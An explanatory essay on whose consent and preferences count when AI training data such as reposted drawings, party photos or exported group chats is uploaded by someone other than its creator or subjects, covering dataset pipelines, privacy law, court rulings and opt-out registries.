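# Whose preferences count when AI training data is uploaded by someone else

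## The people connected to a piece of training data

Developers train AI systems on very large collections of text, images and conversations, much of it from the public web. Someone made each item, someone uploaded it, and it may show or describe someone. These are often different people. For example, a fan reposts a drawing, a guest posts a photo of other guests, or a customer pastes a friend's email into a chatbot. The uploader may have agreed to the item's use in AI training, or at least not objected, while the maker and the people in the picture never heard of it. This difference matters for deciding who may permit the training, and for the less familiar problem of whose wishes a system picks up when it learns from the item.

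### The roles

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest list of roles. This audit of a public image dataset extends a scheme from *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (Khan and Hanna, 2022) that connects each stage of building a dataset with the people it might harm.

Four of the roles exist whether or not the data is used for AI. The *data subject* is the person the data is about, such as someone whose face is in a photo or whose address is in its caption. The *creator* made the work. Hong and colleagues call this person the data owner, because whoever takes a photo or writes a text usually holds the copyright at first. Copyright can change hands, though, so the current owner may not have made the work. The *uploader* puts a copy online or hands it to a service, as when a photographer's company posts a picture for marketing.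 The *host* runs the site where that copy is stored and sets the terms on which programs may collect it.

The next group builds datasets and models. A *web archiver* copies public web pages in bulk. For many public datasets, this is the nonprofit Common Crawl. A *curator* selects and formats part of the archive for training, and a *model developer* trains a model on it. The *model subject* is a person the finished model makes a decision about, such as a job applicant whose application it screens. That person does not have to appear in the training data.

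Two other groups are easy to overlook. A *bystander* is someone captured by another person's device, post or account who had no part in the decision. An *affected person* is anyone with interests at stake in the use of the data or the resulting model, whether or not they supplied data.

One person can hold several roles. A woman who posts a selfie is the data subject, creator and uploader, and if she posts it on a website she runs, she is also the host. Consent is simple in principle in her case because there is only one person to ask.

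### From upload to model

The best-documented route from a web page to a model is through two public datasets, LAION-5B and CommonPool. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presented 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. *DataComp* (Gadre and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion pairs. Neither dataset is new, but companies often do not disclose what they train on, so outsiders rely on public datasets to check how collection works. Developers also trained Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used image generator, on parts of LAION-5B.

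When a woman posts a photograph on a social network, she knows who took it and who is in it. She knows more about it than anyone who handles it later will. The camera may have written a date, a location and an owner's name into the file as Exif metadata. The page shows her account name and may also show a credit line or comments that name the people in the picture.

Some of this information can disappear during upload. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), some social media sites remove metadata at that point. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), made 59 uploads of them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. The platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's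 own checking tools can read. These signals recorded that a file was AI-made, not who made it, so the test is only indirect evidence about authorship information. But platforms would presumably also strip a photographer's name from the same kind of metadata.

Next, Common Crawl copies the page. It has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. The snapshot keeps the page's address and text, including any credit line, so little information is lost at this step. But if the woman deletes her photo a week later, the old snapshot still lists it.

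The largest loss of information happens when the curator extracts images from the archive. A program scans the pages for the HTML tag that places an image and takes the address of the image file and the alt text, a short description that web authors add for screen readers and search engines. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that the extraction ignores the address of the page on which the image appeared. The account name, credit line, comments and the site's terms are lost too.

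The address of an image file is a poor guide to who stored it, because many sites keep their pictures on another company's servers. Lee and colleagues looked at the 50 domains that supplied the most images to an English-language sample of CommonPool. Content delivery networks, which store copies of files for other sites, supplied 27.1% of those images, and website-hosting services supplied another 18.6%. An address at amazonaws.com, for example, shows that somebody stored a file with Amazon, but not who.

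The curators then download the images, discard most of them and publish a table. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match, to cut about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. Each row of their table has an identifier, the image address, the caption, the picture's dimensions, the match score, and two automatic scores for sexual content and watermarks. The CommonPool table in *DataComp* also has a digital fingerprint of the file and the coordinates of any faces that the software detected. It has no column for who is pictured, who took the photo or who posted it.

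The table contains image addresses but no images, so each model developer has to download the images from the hosts again. CommonPool's curators recommend a free program for this, img2dataset. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the program by default shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels, re-encodes it and saves the caption alongside. A small signature in the corner of a large drawing may well become illegible. But the program can also recover a name, because it reads any Exif tags that survived the upload and stores them in a separate record. This is rare. Lee and colleagues found a filled-in copyright tag on about 2.3% of the English-language images they checked, though Hong and colleagues did find full names in the tags for artist and camera owner.

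Training on such pairs uses the pixels and the caption, not the separate record. The developer's software adjusts the model's weights a little with each batch of examples, but it doesn't track which weights are connected to which images, or which images to which people. Models memorise some pictures and can reproduce them almost exactly, but even a perfect reproduction comes with no information about who made the picture or what anyone agreed to.

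Much of this loss is a design choice. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators also publish the page address, which would bring back the site's terms and often the uploader's account. This would help data subjects much less, because nobody records the name of a stranger in the background when a photo is uploaded. The page address also would not settle who created the work. Lee and colleagues found it extremely difficult to trace ownership on the web, so they counted whoever placed an image on a page as its owner and assumed that this person had respected the copyright. This shortcut is reasonable for an audit of millions of images, but it identifies the wrong person when a work has been reposted.

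### Three cases

Three invented cases show how differently the roles can fall.

An illustrator publishes a drawing on her own website under her name. A fan saves it and reposts it on an image board without her name. Common Crawl copies the image board.

A guest at a birthday party on a café terrace takes a photo and posts it on a social network. The photo shows another guest's child and, behind the child, a passer-by who doesn't know anyone is taking pictures.

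Six friends use a private group chat to plan a holiday, complain about work and discuss the illness of a colleague who is not in the group. One member posts the whole conversation on a public forum because he finds it funny.

| Role | Reposted illustration | Party photo | Exported group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Nobody, unless the drawing portrays a real person | The child and the passer-by | All six members and the colleague |
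| Creator | The illustrator | The guest with the camera | Each member, for their own messages |
| Uploader | The fan | The same guest | The member who exported the chat |
| Host | The image board | The social network | The forum |
| Bystander | Nobody | The child and the passer-by | The other five members and the colleague |
| Web archiver, curator, model developer | Organisations with no contact with the illustrator or the fan | Organisations with no contact with the guest, the child or the passer-by | Organisations with no contact with the members or the colleague |
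| Model subject | Anyone whom the trained model later assesses | Anyone whom the trained model later assesses | Anyone whom the trained model later assesses |
| Others affected | Illustrators who compete with the model for commissions | The child's parents | The colleague's family |

The fan's only connection to the drawing is that he posted it. The guest is in a stronger position because she took the photo and probably owns the copyright, but that does not give her a parent's authority to decide for the child in it. The exported chat is the most confusing of the three because the member who posted it is an uploader, a creator and a data subject. He can speak for part of the file, so it is easy to mistake his agreement for everybody's.

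### How the LAION-5B curators answered the consent question

Curators often publish a datasheet with a dataset, a standard questionnaire about where the data came from and how others should use it. It includes a question about whether "the individuals in question" consented to the collection and use of their data. In the LAION-5B datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues report that nobody notified these individuals. On consent, they explain that they follow each site's robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch, and conclude that "users consent to their sites being crawled". They add that the people in a photograph "might not have given their consent to its upload".

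The question was about individuals, but the first half of the answer is about websites. Whoever runs a site writes its robots.txt, so on this reasoning the host is the party that consents. That is fine for the selfie on the woman's own website. For the party photo, it means that a social network's settings are treated as the guest's consent, and the guest's consent is treated as the child's and the passer-by's. The added sentence is a real concession, and a more precise one than it may seem, because it places the gap at the upload, before any crawler arrives. If the passer-by never agreed to the posting of the photo, a crawler's compliance with the site's rules cannot make up for it.

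The same datasheet has a question about withdrawing consent. People could look themselves up with LAION's search tool (which has since gone offline), ask the host to delete the file, or ask LAION to remove the link. They would only do so if they suspected they were in the dataset. Deleting a file from one host also leaves copies elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced a military document with a US social security number on it to a social media account in the same person's name, and found that CommonPool had picked up a copy from a second site.

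As with LAION-5B, the datasheet for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large pool of web text, reports that the curators notified nobody and answers the consent question by pointing to robots.txt.

### Permission and evidence

Developers use the data they collect differently depending on the kind of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns the regularities of a very large general collection, for example by predicting the next word of a text or matching captions to images. LAION-5B and CommonPool are used for this. *Preference learning* uses comparisons, ratings or choices. For example, people pick the better of two chatbot answers, and after many such picks a model can predict what people will prefer. *Value learning* is the wider aim of inferring what people want from their behaviour or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The three overlap in practice. A model pretrained on the web has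 already learned from many complaints, wish lists and thank-you notes, which are evidence of what people wanted, before a developer collects any ratings.

So an item of training data raises two separate questions: who may permit its use, and whose preferences it reveals. The authority to permit its use can belong to someone who left no trace in the file, such as the child's parents or a publisher that has bought the rights to the illustration. The file can also be evidence of the preferences of someone who was never asked for permission.

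The gap between revealing a preference and giving permission is widest in the group chat. Suppose one of the friends writes that she dreads the holiday and is only going to please the others. Her message is good evidence of what she wants, better than most of what she would say in a survey, but she never agreed to its publication. The member who posted the chat did agree, though his agreement may not count for much, and her message reveals nothing about how he feels about the holiday. Conversely, an illustrator who releases her work under a free licence has clearly permitted the uses it covers, but her drawings tell a developer almost nothing about how she would want an AI system to treat her.

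Posting the party photo is some evidence that the guest liked it or wanted her friends to see it, but it is no evidence about the passer-by's preferences, because the photo reflects no choice of his. A system that learns social norms from millions of such photos might still treat him as someone who does not mind appearing in them.

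## Does one person's posting permit the use of another's data?

A common defence of training on web data is that the material was already public. Set out in full, this argument from public availability has three premises:

1. The material was openly accessible.
2. Whoever made it accessible was entitled to do so for everyone it concerns.
3. Making material accessible permits any later use of it.

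The conclusion is that training on the material needs no further permission. For a woman who posts a selfie on her own website, only the last premise is seriously disputed. When someone else uploads the picture, all three premises can be false.

### Open to readers or open to crawlers

The drawing on the image board is openly accessible as a plain matter of fact, since anyone can load the page and a crawler can copy it.

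The party photo is less clear, even if the guest's account is public. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a request by the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In the judgment, which the organisation has published, the judges noted that anyone could already read these posts and find them through search engines, but that outsiders could not easily scrape them. So a photo can be open to human visitors but largely closed to crawlers, though Meta, as the host, doesn't need a crawler to access it.

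The group chat is accessible only because one member broke a confidence. Hong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's authors replied that removal was up to the website, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Anyone could technically access the records, but the person who put them online may have had no right to do so.

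### Free to post, but not to agree for others

Calling an uploader "entitled" to post other people's data can mean that the uploader did nothing wrong by posting it, or that the uploader had the authority to give permission on those people's behalf. The argument that posting the data permits its use depends on that authority, but the usual evidence only shows that the posting was acceptable.

If local law lets the guest photograph a café terrace and post the picture, she has done nothing wrong by doing so. But she still can't consent to anything on the passer-by's behalf, just as a man may describe his neighbour's house to a friend but can't give the friend permission to walk in.

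Authority over someone else's affairs has to come from somewhere, such as parenthood or an appointment as their agent. Neither the fan nor the guest has anything of the kind. If the child's mother had posted the photo, the premise would be much more plausible for the child, at least until the child was old enough to object, and it would still fail for the passer-by. In the group chat, even a unanimous vote of the six friends would not cover the colleague whose illness they discussed. (How several people should decide together about one file is a separate problem.)

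As Hong and colleagues point out, the people in the material may not know it is online, so their silence can't count as agreement. This also weakens any remedy that relies on them to complain.

A defender could answer that consent was implied. Everyone at a party can see the phones, and anyone who walks past a café terrace accepts that strangers may look at him and perhaps catch him in a picture. The argument has some force for the party guests. But even if the passer-by accepted being in the background of a holiday photo, it doesn't follow that he accepted whatever anyone later does with it.

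### Does posting permit every later use?

The best-known theory against that further step is *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and developed in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. In her account, privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of the setting it comes from, not on whether it is secret or public. Describing a flow means naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms in confidence. If a doctor passes the same information to a patient's employer, the flow breaks the norm because the recipient and the terms have changed.

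For the party photo, the sender is the guest, the recipients are her friends and perhaps some strangers, and the terms are roughly that people may look and comment. Training adds a company as a recipient, along with new terms that let it copy the photo and build a product with it. The member who posted the group chat on the forum had already broken the chat's norms, and training breaks them again. The illustrator published her drawing for strangers to see, so a large audience does not violate any norms. She would object to her name being missing, or to a company using her work to build something that competes with her.

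Nissenbaum treats a flow of information that departs from the norm as a warning sign, but not always as wrong. The next step is to compare the old and new practices by their effects on people's interests and on the purposes of the setting. Training on the party photo might pass this test if it did the passer-by no harm and helped many others. It would then be justified by those effects, not by the fact that the guest posted the photo.

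The theory has a known difficulty with changing norms. If companies train on public posts for long enough, everyone will come to expect it, and the practice would then be acceptable under a norm based only on expectation. The comparison of interests is meant to prevent this, though people will disagree about its result.

*Practical obscurity* is a related idea from American law. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's file on a man's criminal record. Many such entries are public at the courthouses and police stations where they originate. The Supreme Court still found a privacy interest in the compiled file, because a summary in one place differs from records that someone could gather only by searching diligently in many places. The case shows that information can be public to different degrees, but it concerned freedom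 of information requests, so it does not settle anything about scraping.

For AI, the loss of obscurity is a stronger objection to datasets than to models. A picture of an unnamed stranger on a terrace is obscure among billions of others, but a searchable dataset makes it easier to find. Training a model on the picture may not, because a model usually retains little of a picture it was trained on only once. The exception is material that the model memorises.

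How shared data is used in practice also counts against the premise. Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, recalls that Stanford researchers turned a live stream from a San Francisco laundromat into a dataset, which Chinese military researchers later used. Stanford then withdrew the dataset but could not undo that use. Whoever put the stream online presumably had not meant to permit it, and the customers had only come to do their laundry.

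Taking part in something online is not the same as consenting to the use of the resulting data either. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) argues that meaningful participation requires people to be informed before they can consent, and to consent before they can gain agency, which means some power over the outcome. By this standard, a person who posted a photo in 2012 could not have consented to its use in training an image generator, because she could not have known about that use.

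Ajmani and colleagues interviewed twelve people: three AI researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They used the interviews to describe a "reluctant data contributor", someone whom AI developers often involve without consent. The sample cannot show how common this reluctance is, especially because the researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums. The ladder is also a moral position that they brought to the interviews, so the findings illustrate it more than they test it.

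None of this refutes the weaker premise that posting permits the uses people could reasonably expect. Most people who put a photo on a public page expect strangers to see it and search engines to index it. Whether they also expect AI training depends on when they posted and what the host had told them. These are the uploader's expectations, and the passer-by may not share them.

### What the replies establish

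The most frequent reply, that nobody can ask billions of people, is true. CommonPool's curators would not know whom to write to, since their table does not record who is pictured. The Cologne judges similarly accepted that developers can often hardly obtain consent with reasonable effort.

But this reply shows only that individual requests for permission are the wrong remedy. It leaves open whether people had a claim in the first place. A developer who cannot ask can still leave out photos of children, strip names and phone numbers, or act on requests for removal. A stronger version of the reply is that a rule nobody can follow cannot bind anyone. Developers could follow this one, though, by not using the material. Models would then learn from less data, so the reply depends on how much everyone would lose as a result.

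A better reply is that people may read and write about others without permission, as biographers and gossips do. This reply does concern entitlement, and it is the strongest of the three because it makes the uploader's authority irrelevant. If the passer-by has no claim against people who look at a photo of him and learn from it, nobody had to waive one for him.

Salvaggio objects to the idea that AI systems have a "right to learn", since a model does not exist until someone has trained it on the data. The defender can say that the right belongs to the developers. A stronger objection is that humans' freedom to learn from other people's material also has limits. Someone who knowingly reads a stranger's leaked medical file needs an excuse, unlike someone who looks at a street scene, and repeating the file's contents is worse. So the reply is strong for the terrace photo, from which a model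 mostly learns what terraces and parties look like, but much weaker for the chat, because the text includes the colleague's illness and a model might reproduce it.

The last reply is that a veto for everyone who appears in a text or picture would suppress criticism and journalism. A politician, for example, should not be able to block a report about a bribe he took. This reply, too, is partly about entitlement, because it shows that a data subject's claim cannot be absolute. But it only rules out a veto, and leaves room for milder remedies, such as letting people object while allowing the company to refuse for good reasons.

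Journalism also needs the particular person, while most training does not. A report on a politician's bribe is worthless if it leaves out the politician, but an image model would be just as good without any particular passer-by. The difference is smaller for text about public figures, because many people now look things up with chatbots, which might give more flattering answers about a politician if he could remove critical reports from their training data. A sensible rule would therefore distinguish between someone's public conduct and their accidental presence in the background.

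### People who are not the company's customers

Most privacy laws assume a relationship between one person and one organisation that handles her data. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) examines people outside any such relationship, such as a pedestrian recorded at a crossing by a driverless taxi's sensors. The article tests EU law, one of the most comprehensive systems in the world, and finds its protection of these people inadequate. The passer-by on the terrace is in a similar position, though his case involves training data rather than vehicle sensors. He is even further removed from the company, because it gets his data through the guest.

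The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when it is public. A company that trains on such data needs a legal basis, and consent is only one of several. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which involves three tests. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

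A developer who relies on this basis doesn't have to claim that anyone consented. Public availability is one factor to weigh. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, listed others in a December 2024 opinion. They include the relationship between the person and the company, the source of the data, and whether the person supplied it directly. For the passer-by, most of these factors count against the company.

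The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sex life. The GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data "manifestly made public" by the person it is about. The exception would apply if the chat member's colleague posted about her own illness, but not if he posted about it. For sensitive data, then, the law mostly does not let an uploader decide for everyone concerned.

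The GDPR also gives companies duties towards people whose data they got from another source. Under Article 14, a company must tell them who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it got it, normally within a month. If that is impossible or would take a disproportionate effort, the company can publish the information instead. Web-scale collection would hardly be workable without this exception, but it leaves the passer-by with only a notice on a website that he has no reason to visit.

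### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Cologne judges applied these rules to Meta in urgent proceedings, which allowed only a summary assessment. Meta wanted to train on anything adult users had ever posted publicly, including photos and comments.

For users' posts about themselves, the judges' conclusion depended on the date. Meta announced on 10 June 2024 that it would start training on user data on 26 June. Although it then postponed the plan, the judges held that anyone who posted after 26 June had to expect such use. They found no such expectation for older posts. In their view, other AI companies' scraping of the web did not determine what people could legitimately expect, and developing a freestanding AI model went far beyond ordinary product improvement.

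This clearly rejects the idea that posting permits any later use. Meta still won on the older posts, because users could set them to private or object to the training. The date is a little uncomfortable, though, because it means a company can change what people have to expect by announcing its plans.

The people who appear in other people's posts did not have these options. The judges acknowledged that an objection protects them only if the account holder makes it. This applies even to people who use Meta's services themselves. Nobody could object for the accounts of institutions such as schools and kindergartens. The judges also recognised that photos of children would end up in the data.

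The judges allowed the training anyway, mainly because they thought the risk of concrete harm was small. The posts were already public, and a detail that occurs only once would probably get lost in the mass of data. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details, including names, phone numbers and bank details, although faces in photos remained recognisable, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The judges therefore allowed training on a photo of a passer-by because they thought it would hardly hurt him, without finding that the person who posted it had agreed on his behalf.

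The judges were certain that the training set would contain sensitive data. They held that people can waive the prohibition on using such data only for themselves, so the exception for data made public could not cover posts about others. The prohibition should then have applied, but the judges held that when a company is not looking for sensitive data, it takes effect only after the person concerned asks for the data's removal.

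They relied on a 2019 EU Court of Justice ruling that search engines have to examine sensitive results when someone complains. They also reasoned that EU lawmakers, who want Europe to lead in trustworthy AI, could not have meant to make large-scale training impossible.

The comparison with search engines is weak. A woman can search for her own name and complain about the results, but the colleague in the group chat has no such way to find out whether a company has trained on the conversation. If she does find out, it may be too late, because, as the judges noted, developers can only partly delete data from a trained model. The judges left it to any main proceedings to consider whether to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

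### Russmedia and the duty to check

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU decided a case about an uploader who had no authority to post another person's data. According to the court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site in August 2018 stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number, and she had not agreed to any of it. The site's owner, Russmedia, took the advertisement down within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

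The Court held that Russmedia was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, because internet users could see it only because of the marketplace. Marketplace operators must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, they must refuse to publish unless the person shown has given explicit consent or another exception applies. They must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying these advertisements. The liability exemption for hosting services does not release them from these duties.

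For these advertisements, the host may no longer assume that an uploader is entitled to post. It has to check without waiting for a complaint. This is hard to reconcile with the Cologne view that the prohibition on using sensitive data takes effect only on request. Like Russmedia, Meta publishes what its users upload. But the Court of Justice ruled on publication, while the Cologne judges ruled on training with posts that were already public.

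The ruling's reach is also uncertain. The lawyers writing on LexBlog warn against drawing broad conclusions from a case with such specific facts, a severe breach of privacy on an online marketplace. The ruling would help the passer-by very little, since an ordinary photo of a man walking past a café is not normally sensitive data. The Court also did not decide what a curator owes to the people in the copies it collects. But the duty to hinder copying matters for AI training, because if courts applied it to social networks, hosts would have a legal reason to keep crawlers away from sensitive posts, whatever the uploader wanted.

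### "Publicly available" in US state law

Several US states have general privacy laws that take nearly the opposite approach. They exclude "publicly available" information from the definition of personal data, so rights such as deletion do not apply to it. How much information is excluded depends on how each state defines "publicly available".

Virginia's definition of publicly available information includes information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" is lawfully available to the general public. The source can be widely distributed media, the consumer, or a person to whom she disclosed the information, unless she restricted it to a specific audience. California's definition is similar but excludes biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge.

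This comes close to making the uploader's authority a legal presumption. The colleague told a friend about her illness, and the friend's group chat ended up on a forum. The colleague would have to argue that she had restricted the news to a specific audience, which seems right for something told in confidence but may be hard to prove. The passer-by disclosed nothing, so a business would have to argue that the guest's social network post counts as widely distributed media. Both cases depend heavily on what the business could reasonably believe, and a business that collects billions of items will know very little about any one of them.

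Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink these exemptions to limit indiscriminate scraping for AI. Their audit of CommonPool supports this: they estimate that the dataset includes at least 136,000 images of résumés, and they also found credit card and passport numbers. People send out résumés to find jobs, but an exemption that depends on public access applies whether a résumé is used for hiring or for AI training.

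### The proposed GDPR amendments

The EU may soon write AI training into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The member states at first opposed the new article on AI in a draft of 15 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). By October they had changed their minds. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October, against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that.

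The Council's text would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. The privacy group noyb strongly opposes this, arguing in *AI* (2026) that using data this way would automatically become lawful, even for data about people who were never customers of an AI company.

The second half of this is right and is the part that matters for bystanders, but the first half seems overstated. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the weighing of interests would remain, because it belongs to the legal basis that the new article refers to. People would also have a right to object to any use of their data for AI, whichever legal basis the company chose. Still, companies would initially do the weighing themselves, and people who don't know that a company has their data will not object.

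The text would create a narrow exception for sensitive data. A training set could contain such data only incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would be better for the colleague in the group chat than the Cologne approach, because the company would have to act even if she never asked. But she would depend on the company noticing that a joke on a forum reveals her illness.

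Under the Council's text, pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace direct identifiers, would also not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. A developer who bought such data might then owe people such as the passer-by nothing under the GDPR, and they would have no right to object.

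## Reposted works and opt-outs that do not follow the copy

EU copyright law lets AI developers mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. But an illustrator's opt-out also has to reach any copy that a fan posts on an image board, and she controls neither the copy nor the board.

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the long-term design of the internet, held a workshop on opting out of AI training. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes three ways to attach a preference to a work: by its location on the web, by a note embedded in the file, or by an entry in a registry that recognises the content itself.

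### Rules for an address

The usual location-based opt-out is robots.txt. The illustrator can use this file on her own website to tell AI crawlers to stay away, but it covers only the addresses on her site. When a crawler reaches the image board, it reads the board's robots.txt, which she cannot edit. Cropping the drawing makes no difference, because the rule depends on where the file is, not what it shows. The opt-out covers the copy on the board only if the board itself blocks AI crawlers.

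Her refusal can fail even if nobody copies the drawing, because another website can display it by linking to the file on her server. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, which ran an opt-out registry, explains that a curator who collects the link from the other site never reads her robots.txt. The program that later downloads the images for training usually doesn't read it either, so a refusal she adds after the crawl comes too late for datasets that already list her drawing.

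### Notes inside the file

She can also write the preference into the image file. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, has a photo metadata standard with a field for refusing data mining. C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin and edits, can record separate preferences for different uses, such as training or generating.

If the fan saves the file and posts it unchanged, the note stays in it unless a platform strips the metadata. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* names X and Pinterest among the sites that remove C2PA preferences. A screenshot is a new file and has none of the old metadata. A cropped version may keep the note, depending on the editing program. Copies made before she added the note don't have it, and plain text has no metadata field to hold one.

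Nottingham and Krishnan report two ordinary reasons for stripping metadata: to make files smaller and to protect privacy. The privacy reason puts the interests of creators in conflict with those of data subjects. Stripping all metadata removes an illustrator's opt-out from AI training, but it may also remove the location of a child in a party photo. A platform could delete the location and keep the opt-out, but deleting everything is easier.

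### Can a fingerprint find the copies?

The composer Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that the problem has no solution. He says location-based opt-outs work only on domains the creator controls, while a photo may also appear in an advert on someone else's site. Metadata fails wherever someone removes it or the format has no room for it. He thinks a central directory of opted-out works, with software that scans datasets for matches, would fail too, because the software would miss modified versions, the lyrics within a recording, and screenshots of text.

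He is right about locations and metadata, but the directory would rely on *fingerprints*, short codes that a program computes from the content. A common older method for pictures records the broad pattern of light and dark in 64 bits, so two versions of the same picture get codes that differ in only a few bits. The illustrator would enter her drawing's code in the directory along with her refusal. The curator would compute the code of every downloaded image and look it up.

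The fan's repost would then match on any site, with or without metadata, and the illustrator could change her preference by editing one entry. A light crop would probably still match, but a crop that keeps only one figure from the drawing probably wouldn't.

Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that a 2026 European Commission study found an EU-wide opt-out registry technically feasible. The study proposed a pilot with a central search tool, linked to the industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. It builds on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that combines several kinds of fingerprint. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post in favour of such a registry, says a fingerprint "cannot be removed, changed or otherwise altered during copying". There is nothing to strip from the file, but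 an altered copy produces a new code, which may or may not be close enough to the old one to match.

The opposite error is matching unrelated pictures. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) object in *Content ARCs* that the ISCC's image code uses a decades-old method that produces too many false matches at global scale. If the codes were random, the chance that at least two of *n* images share a 64-bit code would be about 1 − exp(−*n*²/2⁶⁵), which reaches 50% at roughly 5 billion images.

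That figure means that fewer than one colliding pair is expected among 5 billion images. False matches become a problem when curators accept near matches, which they must do to catch cropped copies. Suppose they check the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B against a registry of 80 million works, again with random codes. Exact matching would yield about 0.03 false matches. Allowing up to 4 of the 64 bits to differ would raise the number to about 17,000, and allowing 8 would raise it to about 130 million, or 2% of the dataset. Real pictures resemble each other, so the true numbers would be higher. Longer codes and fingerprints from neural networks do better, though Balan and colleagues point out that a method defined by a trained model is hard to standardize.

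So fingerprinting overcomes Newton-Rex's objection for plain reposts, which robots.txt and metadata cannot handle, but not for the altered copies on his list. It also would not help much with his example of smart glasses, where the wearer films a work in the street and the footage has neither the work's web address nor its metadata. His argument shows that no registry can give creators full control, but a registry could still give them far more than they have now.

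A registry would also need a way to handle false claims. According to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the proposed registry would not "adjudicate ownership", so the fan could register the drawing as his own. The publishers' association STM adds in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies comply. Participants in the 2024 workshop doubted that registries could work across the whole internet and left them out of the first round of standards work.

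### The end of Spawning's registry

The best-known opt-out registry for images was Spawning's Do Not Train. By March 2023 it held opt-outs for about 80 million artworks, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). Individuals had entered only about 40,000 of them through Spawning's search tool, and the rest came through platforms and large rights holders. Stability AI promised to respect the opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.

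However, each entry in the registry was the web address of one file, so the illustrator would have had to find the fan's copy and register it separately. Spawning acknowledged that there was no effective way to tell developers to "never use any image that looks exactly like this one". Using addresses did let developers check the registry before downloading anything and avoid confusing two similar drawings.

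Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, reports that Spawning's Do Not Train registry was discontinued after the company apparently ceased operations in summer 2025. The date is uncertain, because the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* page on datalicenses.pages.dev lists a new feature from September 2025 and describes the public site as under maintenance. An artist who had recorded a refusal only in that registry would have to record it again elsewhere. A registry solves the problem of lost metadata only while someone runs it and developers consult it.

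### Open licences on other people's work

An uploader can also add a permission that the creator never gave. Suppose the fan posts the drawing on a site that lets him choose a licence, and he picks a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse. He has no rights to license, so his choice permits nothing, but the licence looks genuine to a curator.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Their dataset contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. They screened it mainly by source, using only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They therefore left out OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts.

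YouTube lets uploaders choose a Creative Commons licence, so Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks. Because such a mark may refer to a single picture on an otherwise protected page, they checked the 1,000 domains with the most content by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

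This screening is unusually careful, but Kandpal and colleagues concede that mistakes may remain. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a book that is still under copyright. Sites with many contributors are a particular risk. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites under their site-wide licence, and a user there may have pasted a paragraph from someone else's blog. The screening can also exclude genuine permissions. If the illustrator put an open licence on her own small website, the site would fall far outside the top 1,000 domains.

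A registry of genuine licences could help with both problems. The European Commission is funding a prototype, CommonsDB. *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a registry of public-domain and openly licensed works.

### Copies in other people's code repositories

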